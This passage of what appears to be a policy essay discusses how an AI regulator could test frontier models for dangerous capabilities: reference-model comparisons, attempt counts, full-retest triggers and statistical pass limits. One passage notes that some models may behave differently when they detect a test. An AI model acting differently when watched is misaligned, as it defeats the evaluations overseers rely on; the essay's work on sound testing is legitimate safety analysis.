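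Tailored tests would cover what the core tests miss, such as a model's special training or tools. For biology, they would often include a trial with people. In an outside review of Anthropic's biology decision on Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR notes how much the decision depends on labor-intensive tests. Few developers could repeat an eight-week trial for every new version, so the standard has to specify when an older result still counts.

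Anthropic already assesses some models by comparing them with another model. It judged that Claude Opus 5 carried no more biological risk than Claude Mythos 5, and it relied on the finding that Claude Sonnet 5 was less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated test of AI research. This is a sensible way to save effort, but if the result for the reference model is unclear, so is the result for every model compared with it. The reference should be a model that has met the full standard.

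The model used for comparison should also stay the same until another model has had a full test. If each version were compared with the one before and allowed to be 10% more successful, the tenth new version could be 2.6 times as successful as the original. The FDA's rules on updates to medical software guard against a similar drift.

The comparison also needs enough attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. If both versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 37% of the time. Testers need about 56 attempts with each version to have a 90% chance of telling a 30% success rate from a 60% one.

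The draft standard would require a full test whenever a model beats the reference on the core, gains tools that the reference lacked, or has substantial new training. It would also require one when better elicitation makes the old result doubtful, even if the model hasn't changed. Developers should run a full test before publishing a model's weights, since they can't withdraw them afterward.

### Which instruments survive

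Some models may behave differently when they detect a test. More attempts cannot correct for this, so the regulator also needs evidence from ordinary use.

Rapid progress most undermines regulatory tools that rely on slow evidence. A pivotal trial can support a drug for decades, but the results from the trial of 153 novices already applied to older models when they were published in February 2026. A regulator can still reverse the burden of proof, require a minimum number of attempts and specify the analysis in advance. These rules apply to each new model without requiring the regulator to predict its capabilities.

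A limit on how often a dangerous model passes the test is easier to adopt than an approval cutoff based on a posterior probability, because the posterior depends on a prior and there is no agreed prior. Suppose that a dangerous model succeeds on 5% of attempts, a safe one never succeeds, and 59 independent attempts have all failed. Someone who started with a 0.3 probability that the model was dangerous should now put it at 0.02, and someone who started at 0.8 should put it at 0.16. Both can still agree that a dangerous model would fail all 59 attempts less than 5% of the time.

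A strict significance level won't deter applicants from submitting dangerous models, because testing is cheap. If 59 attempts cost $9,900 and release is worth $1 billion, the level would have to be below 0.001% to make a dangerous model not worth submitting. Secret tasks, limits on repeated tests, and penalties for hiding results would have to deter applicants instead.

The regulator will also have few products to show whether its standard is right. If 12 models passed and none later caused the harm in question, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 22% of the models that pass are dangerous. Even that assumes the models are independent and somebody would notice the harm. The FDA could compare hundreds of drug trials before it decided when one was enough. An AI regulator can't wait for such a record, so it should set its first limits cautiously, publish how it chose them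 and give each one a review date.
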